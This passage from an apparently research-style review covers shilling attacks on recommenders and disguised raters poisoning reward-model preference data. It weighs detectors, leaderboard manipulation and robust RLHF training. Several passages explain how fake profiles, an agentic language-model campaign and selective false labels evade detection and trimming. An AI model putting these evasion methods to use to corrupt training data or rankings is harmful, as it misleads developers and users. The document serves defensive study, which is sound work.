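Williams found that general measures like these could not reliably separate fake profiles from unusual real ones, especially when the profiles were short. He added measures tailored to each attack recipe and trained a classifier on simulated fake profiles, so the improved detector needed labels. It wrongly excluded about 3% of real users, but this barely affected the recommendations. The average prediction error rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772 points, a statistically insignificant increase.

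Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that existing detectors had low precision and needed a large amount of training data. The best-known label-free alternative uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise a large table by its main patterns. Mehta and Nejdl (2009), in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, set out a version that works in four steps:

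1. Rescale the ratings so that generous and harsh users become comparable.
2. Calculate how strongly each user's ratings vary together with every other user's.
3. Find the principal components, which are the patterns that account for most of this shared variation.
4. Add up each user's squared weights in the first few components, and flag the users with the smallest totals.

If $w_{cu}$ is user $u$'s weight in component $c$, and the method uses the first $m$ components, the total is

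$$s_u = \sum_{c=1}^{m} w_{cu}^2$$

One component of a film dataset might separate people who like action films from people who like romances. Real users on either side have large weights because their ratings correlate positively with some people's and negatively with others'. A fake profile filled with near-average ratings shows no particular taste, so its weights are small. In an abstract for the ACM RecSys conference, Zunping Cheng and Neil Hurley wrote that the method is highly accurate and relies on fake profiles being highly correlated.

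PCA needs no examples of fake users, but someone still has to decide how many users to flag. It also needs a rating from every user for every item, although most users have rated only a small fraction of the items.

Another approach is to look for items under attack instead of fake users. Williams describes a control chart, a tool from factory quality control, which compares an item's average rating with those of similar items. If the similar items average $\bar X$, and their ratings have a typical standard deviation of $S$, an item with $n$ ratings becomes suspicious when its average exceeds approximately

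$$\bar X + \frac{3S}{\sqrt n}$$

The little-rated, unpopular films in the experiment had about 31 ratings each, averaging 2.61. If $S$ is 1, the limit for their average is about 3.15, and ten fake ratings of 5 would push such a film past it. The popular, well-liked films had about 246 ratings each, averaging 3.82, so an attacker could add 47 fake fives to one before its average crossed the limit for that group. In Williams's tests, small attacks on well-liked films often went undetected. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) applies the same idea to recommenders that describe each item by a learned list of numbers. It uses unexpected shifts in that list to look for false ratings, also without labels.

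### Camouflage against the detectors

Attackers can change their profiles to evade these detectors. *Detection of obfuscated attacks in collaborative recommender systems* (Williams, Mobasher and colleagues, 2006) examines three small changes: adding random noise to the filler ratings, shifting a profile's filler ratings up or down by an amount that varies between profiles, and rating the target one step below the maximum.

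Lowering the target's rating did little to evade detection, but adding noise to the profiles or shifting their ratings worked much better. For short profiles in an average attack, these two changes reduced the detection rate of Williams's classifier by more than 37%. Some disguised profiles meant to bury an item reduced it by more than 50%. On a site without a detector, the noisy and shifted profiles were nearly as effective as the originals.

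Changing the recommender helped more. If two users have rated fewer than 50 of the same items, the recommender can multiply their similarity by $n/50$, where $n$ is the number of items they share. Ten shared items reduce the similarity to a fifth of its original value, so a short fake profile loses most of its influence. With both this discount and the classifier, the largest increase in a target's predicted rating was 0.06 points, compared with 0.86 for the basic recommender.

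Current attacks are far more flexible. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, September 2026) describes a program, built on a language model, that runs a group of fake accounts as a single campaign. The accounts switch between promoting a target item, behaving like ordinary users and doing nothing. The program slows down or changes its approach when the website seems to be suppressing the fake ratings. In one test with unpopular films from MovieLens, the share of real users who saw the target among their top ten recommendations rose from about 0.2% to 4%, compared with about 1.4% for earlier attacks.

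Nguyen and colleagues tested five detectors, including the PCA method. On MovieLens, the PCA method had F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.86 against three earlier attacks but only 0.33 against the new attack. The other four scored 0.32 to 0.36 against the new attack.

The PCA method performed worse than its score of 0.33 suggests. It caught 29.5% of the fake accounts, 37.5% of the accounts it flagged were fake, and it classified 35.5% of all accounts correctly. These figures imply that slightly more than half of the tested accounts were fake and that the method flagged a larger share of real users than of fake ones. At the same rates, on a website where 1% of accounts were fake, less than 1% of the flagged accounts would be fake. However, Nguyen and colleagues ran all their tests on stored public datasets, not against a company's own defences.

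*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent of a targeted false rating. Fake histories promote an item mainly to people who have just viewed a particular popular item, which changes overall statistics relatively little.

### How influence spreads

Williams argued that detectors are useful even against attackers who know about them. The standard attack recipes work because researchers designed them around how recommenders calculate predictions. A profile that departs from the recipe to avoid detection should therefore have less effect, so the attacker needs more profiles, and a larger attack is easier to notice. The noisy and shifted profiles weaken this argument, because they lost little of their effect. The argument mostly fails for reward models, because a rater's influence doesn't depend on resembling other raters.

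A neighbourhood-based recommender spreads influence through similar users. The fake profile in the table has a correlation of −0.43 with User 3, so it would not change the recommendations of someone with User 3's tastes. The filler makes the profile influential as well as inconspicuous. A reward model spreads influence to every response that shares a feature with the chosen one. Suppose a simplified reward model scores a response $x$ as $w\cdot\phi(x)$, a weighted sum of its features. After one training step of size $\eta$ on a pair where the rater chose A over B, the score of any response changes by

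$$\Delta r(x) = \eta\,\big(1-P(A \succ B)\big)\,(\phi_A-\phi_B)\cdot\phi(x)$$

Suppose A and B differ only in that A names a certain brand, and the model initially gives each a 50% chance of winning. If $\eta$ is 0.1, choosing A raises the score of every response that names the brand by 0.05, for any prompt and any user. A disguised rater's honest choices do not add to this effect and only hide the false ones.

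This makes the rater harder to detect, since similarity to neighbours is a much weaker clue. The result is easier to detect, however, because a false preference that applies everywhere can be measured anywhere. An employer can write pairs of responses that are identical except for the brand name and check whether the reward model scores them differently, although this test cannot show who caused the difference.

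Shilling attacks usually promote one item, so the suspicious ratings collect on that item. Someone can also try to make a reward model favour a single response, as in the 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, but an attempt to make it favour a general trait spreads the false choices across many prompts. For example, a disguised rater who favours a brand in 20 pairs may make one false choice on each of 20 different prompts. No single pair looks unusual, so a detector that monitors individual items will miss the attack.

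The control chart can still help if the employer groups pairs by topic. Suppose 200 pairs compare a brand with its rivals, and honest raters favour the brand half the time. The expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of about seven, so the upper limit is about 121. The chart would miss 20 false choices but detect 40. It requires a reliable estimate of how often honest raters favour the brand, for example from choices made before the suspected raters joined, but it doesn't require repeated judgements of the same pair or any record of who the raters are.

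### Assigned pairs and hired raters

Users of a film website choose which films to rate, and their choices can provide evidence of an attack. Williams lists several signs that do not depend on the ratings themselves, such as a very long profile, a focus on little-rated items, or 100 ratings in a minute. If an employer assigns preference pairs at random, an honest rater and a disguised one will have similar lists of pairs. Losing the evidence from item choice makes detection harder, but random assignment also prevents the disguised rater from concentrating on a particular subject.

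Because the employer assigns the pairs, it can also give a suspicious rater the same ones as several trusted colleagues, whereas a film website can't require a suspicious user to rate a particular film. The employer loses part of this advantage if raters may skip pairs or write their own prompts. Skipped pairs are then worth recording, because a rater who skips most subjects and always judges one is choosing items much as a shilling attacker does.

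Most preference datasets have too few judgements per pair for the classic detectors. In Williams's control-chart tests, every film had at least 25 ratings. With one judgement per pair, the pair's average is the rater's own judgement, so every rater's deviation from it is zero. With three judgements on every pair, all pairs have equal weight, and the deviation measure contains the same information as a simple agreement rate.

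The PCA method has the same difficulty. In the earlier example with 100,000 pairs, 100 raters and three raters per pair, 97% of the table of raters and pairs would be empty.

An employer could fill the table of raters' choices by giving every rater the same few hundred pairs. But PCA flags profiles that show no preferences of their own, and a disguised rater who usually chooses honestly does show them. The method would be better at finding careless raters who choose at random, since their choices would not correlate with anyone else's.

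Disguised raters are also harder to detect when they choose between two responses than when they give scores. Every attack that Williams describes gives the target an extreme rating, and some of his tailored measures use the gap between that rating and the filler ratings. A choice of A over B can't be extreme, so it leaves no such gap. Choices do have the small advantage that they don't reflect how generous or harsh a rater is, so the employer can compare raters without rescaling their answers.

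An employer's clearest advantage over a website is its control over who takes part. One attacker can open dozens of accounts on a film website, often with a program. Registration checks make this more expensive, but Williams notes that they also drive away real users whose ratings the site needs. An employer pays its raters and can verify their identities before they start. A 1% attack on a project with 1,000 raters would require ten people to pass the hiring process, or ten convincing false identities.

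However, this advantage mostly helps to prevent attacks. A detector that looks for copies finds nothing when one person works alone, because no other record was produced with the same strategy. Similarity to nearest neighbours becomes useful again if one organiser controls several accounts and the employer gives those accounts enough of the same pairs to rate.

False positives also do more harm when the detector is used on employees. Excluding 3% of real users made almost no difference to Williams's film recommendations, and those users could go on using the site. If an employer dismissed 3% of 1,000 honest raters, 30 people would lose their jobs.

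### Public leaderboards

Public leaderboards of AI models fall between recommender systems and reward model training. On LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts, and the ranking comes from the same Bradley-Terry model that most reward models use.

| | Film or product website | Public leaderboard | Reward-model project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone with an account | Anyone who visits | People the employer hires |
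| Who chooses the items | The user | The voter writes the prompt; the site picks the two models | Usually the employer |
| Judgements per item | Often dozens or hundreds | Usually one per prompt, but many per pair of models | Often one per pair of responses |
| Form of judgement | Usually a score | A choice | A choice, or a score reduced to a choice |
| Usual aim of an attack | Promote one item | Promote one model | Promote one response or change a general trait |
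| Where the influence spreads | To similar users | Through the whole ranking | To responses with the same feature |

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of manipulation on a stored set of more than 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. It tested three strategies: voting falsely, choosing prompts that suit one model, and entering extra models. Each could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places. The false votes and chosen prompts made up at most about 10% of the dataset, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. The researchers did not manipulate the live rankings.

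To counter false voting, Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for people whose votes always improve one model's position. Honest votes on many different models should help some and hurt others. This check is similar to testing whether a rater's choices lean one way on a topic, but it is easier on a leaderboard because the site knows every model that someone might want to promote. An employer checking raters for general traits has no complete list to test. The site would still need a strict threshold. LMArena lists about 300 models, so a test with a 5% false positive rate for each model would wrongly link an honest voter to about 15 of them on average.

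They also suggest preventing people from viewing many comparisons without voting, and requiring voters to log in and verify their identity, which would make leaderboards more like a project with hired raters. Even with these measures, they consider false voting hard to detect if a group shares the work or a voter manipulates only some votes, both of which disguised raters can also do.

A leaderboard could make extra models less useful by refusing to accept many similar entries at once, or by giving more weight to wins by models that already perform well. In Fleisig and colleagues' test, this weighting cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Neither measure has an obvious equivalent in a reward-model project, where raters do not decide which systems produce the responses.

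They propose defending against chosen prompts by sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. Submitting many prompts in one language would then have less effect on the ranking. In reward-model training, the same rule could help a disguised rater. In the earlier example, 200 of 100,000 preference pairs concerned one medicine, and two dishonest raters falsified 20% of the choices about it. If the employer divided all the pairs into 50 equally weighted groups, and the medicine was one of them, its share of the training would rise from 0.2% to 2%, and the false choices would carry ten times as much weight.

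## Limiting the influence of raters who pass every check

An employer can discard a suspected rater's choices, give them less weight, or gather more evidence. Even without a suspect, it can limit the damage by changing how it combines ratings, pays raters or trains the model. Most research on these methods concerns exaggeration, carelessness or altered datasets, not disguised raters.

### What to do with a suspect

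In the earlier project, ten of the 980 honest raters hold an unusual view of a medicine, and the 20 disguised raters imitate them perfectly. This raises the view's apparent support from about 1% to 3%. If the employer removes all 30 raters who express the view, support falls to zero, and the reward model learns nothing from the people who sincerely hold it. The employer could instead give each of the 30 a third of the normal weight on questions about the medicine. They would then count as ten people, and support would return to about 1%.

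Each honest dissenter loses two-thirds of their influence this way, but the imitators make up for the loss by choosing the same responses. The dissenters also keep their jobs. However, this works only if the employer knows roughly what share of the suspects are imitators and the imitation is exact. If the 20 disguised raters also prefer dangerously high doses, which the ten honest ones do not, their false choices about doses still count as much as those of nearly seven ordinary raters.

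Reliability weights based on agreement would not have the same effect, because they would reduce the ten dissenters' influence even in a project without imitators. Removing raters can also change the results. In one case, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed some majority verdicts on harmful prompts. Either way, the employer can limit the harm to honest dissenters by acting only on the subject under suspicion, which leaves them full influence on everything else.

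Adding a second check takes time but spares more honest people. In the earlier example, the comment check flagged about 16 of 20 disguised raters along with 34 honest ones. Suppose a second check catches 80% of disguised raters and flags 5% of honest ones. If the employer acts only on people flagged by both checks, that leaves about 13 disguised raters and two honest ones. This works only if the two checks make unrelated errors. Reading more comments by the same people would mostly flag the same vague writers again, whereas showing those people pairs with a rival medicine's name would provide a different kind of evidence.

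An expert's opinion of the suspect's choices is weak evidence, because the expert may have different preferences. Liu and colleagues calculated how many pairs an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful rater from one who sometimes chooses at random. On three of four preference datasets, the expert would need to check 100 to 500 pairs, even if they knew what share of the population preferred each response. Checking 50 suspects would take 5,000 to 25,000 expert judgements. Liu and colleagues note that an employer who could afford that many could have the experts rate the data instead.

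### Combining ratings with a median

Some ways of combining ratings give raters less reason to lie. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In the earlier example, three raters wanted a chatbot's formality to be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the third raised the average by reporting 1.0. If the developer takes the median instead, the result is 0.5 whether the third rater reports 0.8 or 1.0. Reporting 0.4 would lower the median to 0.4, further from what that rater wants. The first rater cannot gain by lying either, and the second already has the result they want.

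Using the median of the raters' answers protects better against extreme answers than against additional dishonest raters. Suppose 100 honest raters give answers spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and ten disguised raters all report 1.0. The average rises from 0.50 to about 0.55, but the median rises only to 0.51. But if the honest answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both rise to about 0.55. A small group can therefore move the median most easily on subjects where honest raters disagree widely.

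A chatbot has many features besides formality, and raters report choices between responses instead of numbers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the idea to this setting. They assume that each rater scores a response by a weighted sum of known features and wants the finished chatbot to score highly on their own weights. If $J_i$ is how well the chatbot suits rater $i$, $D_i^*$ is the data the rater produces honestly, $\tilde D_i$ is any dishonest alternative and $D_{-i}$ is everyone else's data, a strategyproof method $\hat\pi$ satisfies

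$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

The developer wants to maximize the average of $J_i$ over all $k$ raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can eliminate almost all of this average under one of the methods by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

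Strict strategyproofness can also make the average outcome for raters much worse. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either let one rater decide everything or allow only two possible outcomes. Suppose one rater out of 100 decides and slightly prefers chatbot A to chatbot B, while the other 99 want B and get no benefit from A. The method chooses A, which is worth 1 to one person and 0 to the rest, for an average of 0.01, although B would have averaged almost 1. In general, with $k$ raters, the worst-case result of any strictly strategyproof method is at most $1/k$ of the best possible average, however many pairs the raters judge.

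To avoid this cost, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie, and assume that the developer can adjust every feature of the chatbot independently. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights separately from that rater's choices.
2. Calculate a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, allowing every combination of plausible values.
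4. Choose the chatbot that scores best under the least favourable of these medians.

If we ignore errors in the estimates, the best chatbot has as much of a feature as possible when the feature's median weight is positive, and as little as possible when it is negative. Each rater in effect gets one vote on whether the chatbot should have more or less of each feature, so exaggerating a preference gains nothing and judging more pairs brings no extra votes. But this requires the developer to record who made each choice.

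A rater can still gain a little by exploiting errors in the estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain is no more than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of pairs each rater judges. The factor $\kappa_i$ is larger when the rater's pairs reveal less about their opinion of some possible chatbots. Giving every rater four times as many pairs halves the limit. An employer can keep $\kappa_i$ small by assigning pairs that vary in every feature, and raters cannot change it because it does not depend on their choices.

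If everyone reports honestly, the average falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and another factor for how well the pairs cover the best chatbot. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from errors in the estimates, and it grows with the number of raters. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, an employer would need four times as many pairs from each of them.

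These measures don't stop a paid manipulator from getting what they want. If a rater wants the chatbot to praise a certain medicine, the method treats that as the rater's preference and gives them an incentive to report it sincerely. Taking the median limits each manipulator to one vote per feature, which protects well when few raters are dishonest and most honest raters disagree with them. But if a subject has only five qualified raters and two are dishonest, the manipulators need just one honest rater to agree with them to form a majority.

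### Weights that change with later evidence

Hao and Duan propose giving more influence to raters whose judgements later prove accurate. In their model, raters report how likely each response is to be the better one, and the developer averages the reports using a weight for each rater. After each round, the developer learns which responses customers really preferred. If $\hat p_{ij}$ is the probability rater $i$ reported for pair $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if customers preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, the rater's weight becomes

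$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat p_{ij}-y_j\big)^2\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs in the round and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weights change. All the weights fall, but those of accurate raters fall more slowly.

Because the error is squared, raters keep the most influence by reporting honestly. Suppose a rater correctly believes that the first response has a 70% chance of being preferred. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, whereas exaggerating to 1.0 gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.12. If every pair were like this one, the honest rater would end with about three times the weight of the one who exaggerates.

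Hao and Duan prove that, with these weights, the average extra error compared with the most accurate rater approaches zero as the rounds continue. In a simulation with five raters and 50 pairs per round, the weights came to reflect the raters' accuracy, though the researchers generated the raters' opinions and the customers' preferences at random.

Hao and Duan also argue that a median would encourage lying in their setting. This seems to contradict the previous example because the two papers make different assumptions about what raters want. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about the finished chatbot, while Hao and Duan assume that raters want the system to keep using their reports. If the system uses only the median, raters with that goal try to guess where the middle will be, and they can all settle on the same arbitrary number.

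To set the weights, the developer has to know which response customers preferred in every pair. Chatbot customers usually see only one response, so the developer would have to show them both. A developer with that much customer data could train the reward model on it directly and would need the raters less. Customers can also be wrong. They might prefer a clear and friendly answer that recommends a dangerous dose.

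An honest rater whose taste differs from the customers' loses influence under this rule, but a disguised rater may lose very little. For example, a rater might report honestly on 98% of pairs but, on the 2% that concern the medicine, report 1.0 for the favourable response when they believe its real chance is 30%. If the honest reports have an expected error of 0.21, the rater's average error rises only to about 0.22, and after 100 rounds they still have about 89% of an honest colleague's weight. The rule therefore deters exaggeration across all subjects, but not targeted false ratings by someone who values the result more than a small loss of influence.

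### Paying for careful work

An employer can also make careful work more profitable than careless work, if it has some way to measure care. Liu and colleagues compare two measures. With expert-based monitoring, an expert judges some of the rater's pairs and the employer counts how often they agree. Self-consistency monitoring counts how often the rater makes the same choice on repeated pairs. If the rater takes care on a share $\eta$ of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, the chance of a match under either measure is

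$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}$$

The number $c$ is how much the measure reveals about a rater's care. For self-consistency, $c$ is $1-\delta$, where $\delta/2$ is the chance that a careful rater changes their mind. For expert monitoring, $c$ is the average of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, where $p$ and $p_e$ are the chances that a careful rater and the expert prefer the first response.

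Suppose a careful rater and the expert would each choose the first response 70% of the time on every pair, so $c$ is 0.16. A rater who is careful on every pair agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 56.4% of the time, only 1.6 points less. If $\delta$ is 0.02, as in Liu and colleagues' main calculations of pay, these two raters repeat their own choices 99% and 89.2% of the time. In practice $\delta$ may well be higher, given how often honest people changed their scores in the earlier studies of repeated questions. But self-consistency is still more informative than agreement with an expert as long as $1-\delta$ is larger than the expert's $c$.

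Rewarding self-consistency is also fairer to honest dissenters than rewarding agreement with an expert. If a careful rater has a 30% chance of choosing the first response and the expert has a 70% chance, they agree on only 42% of pairs. A rater who tossed a coin would agree on 50%, so rewarding agreement would pay the careful rater more for taking less care. If the contract instead rewards consistency on repeated pairs, the dissenter can earn as much as anyone else.

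Liu and colleagues then ask how pay should depend on the matches. A bonus contract pays a base salary, plus a fixed bonus if enough of the checked pairs match. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share that match. They compare each contract with an ideal one, in which the employer can observe care directly. Up to constant factors, the employer's loss compared with the ideal is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\ \text{ for a bonus},\qquad \frac{1}{I\,n}\ \text{ for linear pay},\qquad I=\frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta_*^2}$$

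where $n$ is the number of checked pairs and $\eta_*$ is the level of care in the ideal contract. Going from 100 to 200 checked pairs halves the loss under linear pay but reduces it by only about a third under a bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract makes the loss shrink at a faster rate than linear pay does. The loss arises because raters dislike uncertain income, and the employer has to compensate them for the role of luck in the results. If $\eta_*$ is 0.8 in the example above, expert monitoring needs about 96 times as many checked pairs as self-consistency to provide the same information.

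Suppose the employer pays $5 a week for each percentage point of repeated pairs that match. A rater who starts taking care on all pairs instead of 80% raises the match rate by 9.8 points and earns another $49 a week. This is worthwhile if the rater would accept less than $49 for the extra effort. But a careless rater who always picks the longer response would repeat every choice and earn the full amount.

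A rater with an outside motive can also pass the checks, because always favouring one medicine is consistent. The raters in Liu and colleagues' model weigh only pay against effort. If a manufacturer offers a rater $200 to favour its medicine, the rater can accept and still receive the employer's full payment.

Paying raters for agreeing with an expert would penalise the lie only slightly. If the rater reverses their choices on the 2% of pairs that concern the medicine, agreement on those pairs falls from 58% to 42%. Overall agreement then falls by 0.32 percentage points, which loses the rater $1.60 at $5 a point. To outweigh the $200, the employer would have to pay $625 a point. With 200 checked pairs, chance alone would then typically move an honest rater's weekly pay up or down by about $2,200. Perhaps no ordinary bonus would deter someone who lies out of political conviction or hostility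 to the company.

### Training that tolerates false labels

Other researchers accept that some labels will be false and change the training to reduce their effect. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an outlier term, $\delta_i$, to each preference pair. It lets the reward model attribute a surprising choice to an error or bias in the rating instead of changing its scores to fit. The loss for one pair becomes

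$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}+\delta_i\big)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

The last part charges a price for every outlier, so that most of the $\delta_i$ stay at zero. The best value has a simple formula, which makes the extra computation negligible:

$$\delta_i=\max\Big\{\log\big(\tfrac1\lambda-1\big)-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}),\;0\Big\}$$

This limits how strongly any pair can affect the scores. In the first section's example, the reward model scored response A one point above B, so a rater's choice of A changed the scores with a strength of 0.27 and a choice of B with a strength of 0.73. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the strength cannot exceed 0.3, so a choice of B has only slightly more effect (0.3) than a choice of A (0.27), whether or not the rater lied.

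This protection also reduces the influence of honest minorities. If 73 of 100 people choose A and 27 choose B, a limit of 0.3 raises the predicted probability of A from 73% to about 89%, as if only 11 people had chosen B. The 27 keep more influence than they would if an employer removed them, but much less than their share of the group justifies.

The method allows false labels anywhere in the data, including ones chosen to mislead, but they must be sparse. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned scores is at most proportional to

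$$\frac{4s + C\,m}{n}$$

where $s$ is the number of false labels, $m$ is the number of different prompt-response combinations, $n$ is the number of preference pairs and $C$ is a constant. For this limit to reach zero as the dataset grows, false labels must become an ever smaller share of it. If disguised raters falsify a steady 0.6% of the labels, more data will not bring it to zero. The error is also an average over the whole dataset. If 200 of 100,000 pairs concern one medicine, the scores for answers about it could be badly wrong without much affecting the average.

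Bukharin and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robot-control tasks with several kinds of artificial error, including mistakes on close pairs and a tendency to judge a clip by its last moments. It did better than standard training on every task. A version for DPO also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation with Llama-2 7B, both with the original labels and with some flipped at random. Another language model, Claude 3, judged those comparisons. None of the tests included a rater who lies about one subject.

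Yang and colleagues designed their October 2026 method for deliberate label flips. It gives each pair an impact score, which is the size of the fixed change in the training gradient that flipping its label would cause in a log-linear model. Reversing a label does not alter the score, so an attacker cannot hide a pair by falsifying it. The employer assumes that at most $K$ of the $N$ labels are false, removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest, which form the set $G$. The loss is

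$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i\in G}\log\sigma(z_i)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly the model favours the chosen response, compared with the starting model. The second part is an optional penalty for moving the model's parameters, $\theta$, away from their starting values. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the high-scoring ones less weight.

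Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any set of up to $K$ label flips can move the gradient from that of ordinary training on clean data. One part of the limit accounts for the honest information lost through trimming, and the other for the false labels that survive it. The limit holds for both random and targeted flips, even if the attacker knows the defence, but it does not guarantee that trimming is better than doing nothing.

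The main experiments used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences with 30% of the labels flipped. Yang and colleagues chose that level as a severe test, not as an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far each model's probabilities for 100 candidate responses were from those of a model trained on clean data, with zero meaning no difference.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips aimed at a target model |
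|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming with the penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the false labels, along with many honest ones, so about a quarter of the remaining labels were still false. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement in that column, and trimming added a little more. An existing method designed for differences between training data and later use did even better, at 0.103.

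The last row shows a 2024 method that corrects for a known rate of random errors. It was the best defence against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, where it produced a model nearly four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. An employer who treats deliberate lies as random noise could therefore make them more harmful.

These defences also change the model when nobody is lying. With no false labels, the penalty alone produced a difference of 0.069. When the employer wrongly assumed that 30% of the labels were false, trimming produced a difference of 0.018 and soft trimming 0.007. In further tests on three datasets, trimming combined with the penalty performed better than ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels, but with fewer flips the defence could do more harm than the attack. The four cautious raters in the earlier example would corrupt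 only about 0.6% of the labels.

Such raters might also lie on pairs that trimming keeps. If two responses differ only in the brand they recommend, their features are probably very similar, so the pair has a low impact score. Trimming would remove few choices made by a rater who always picks the same brand on such pairs, but it would remove honest raters' choices between the responses that differ most.
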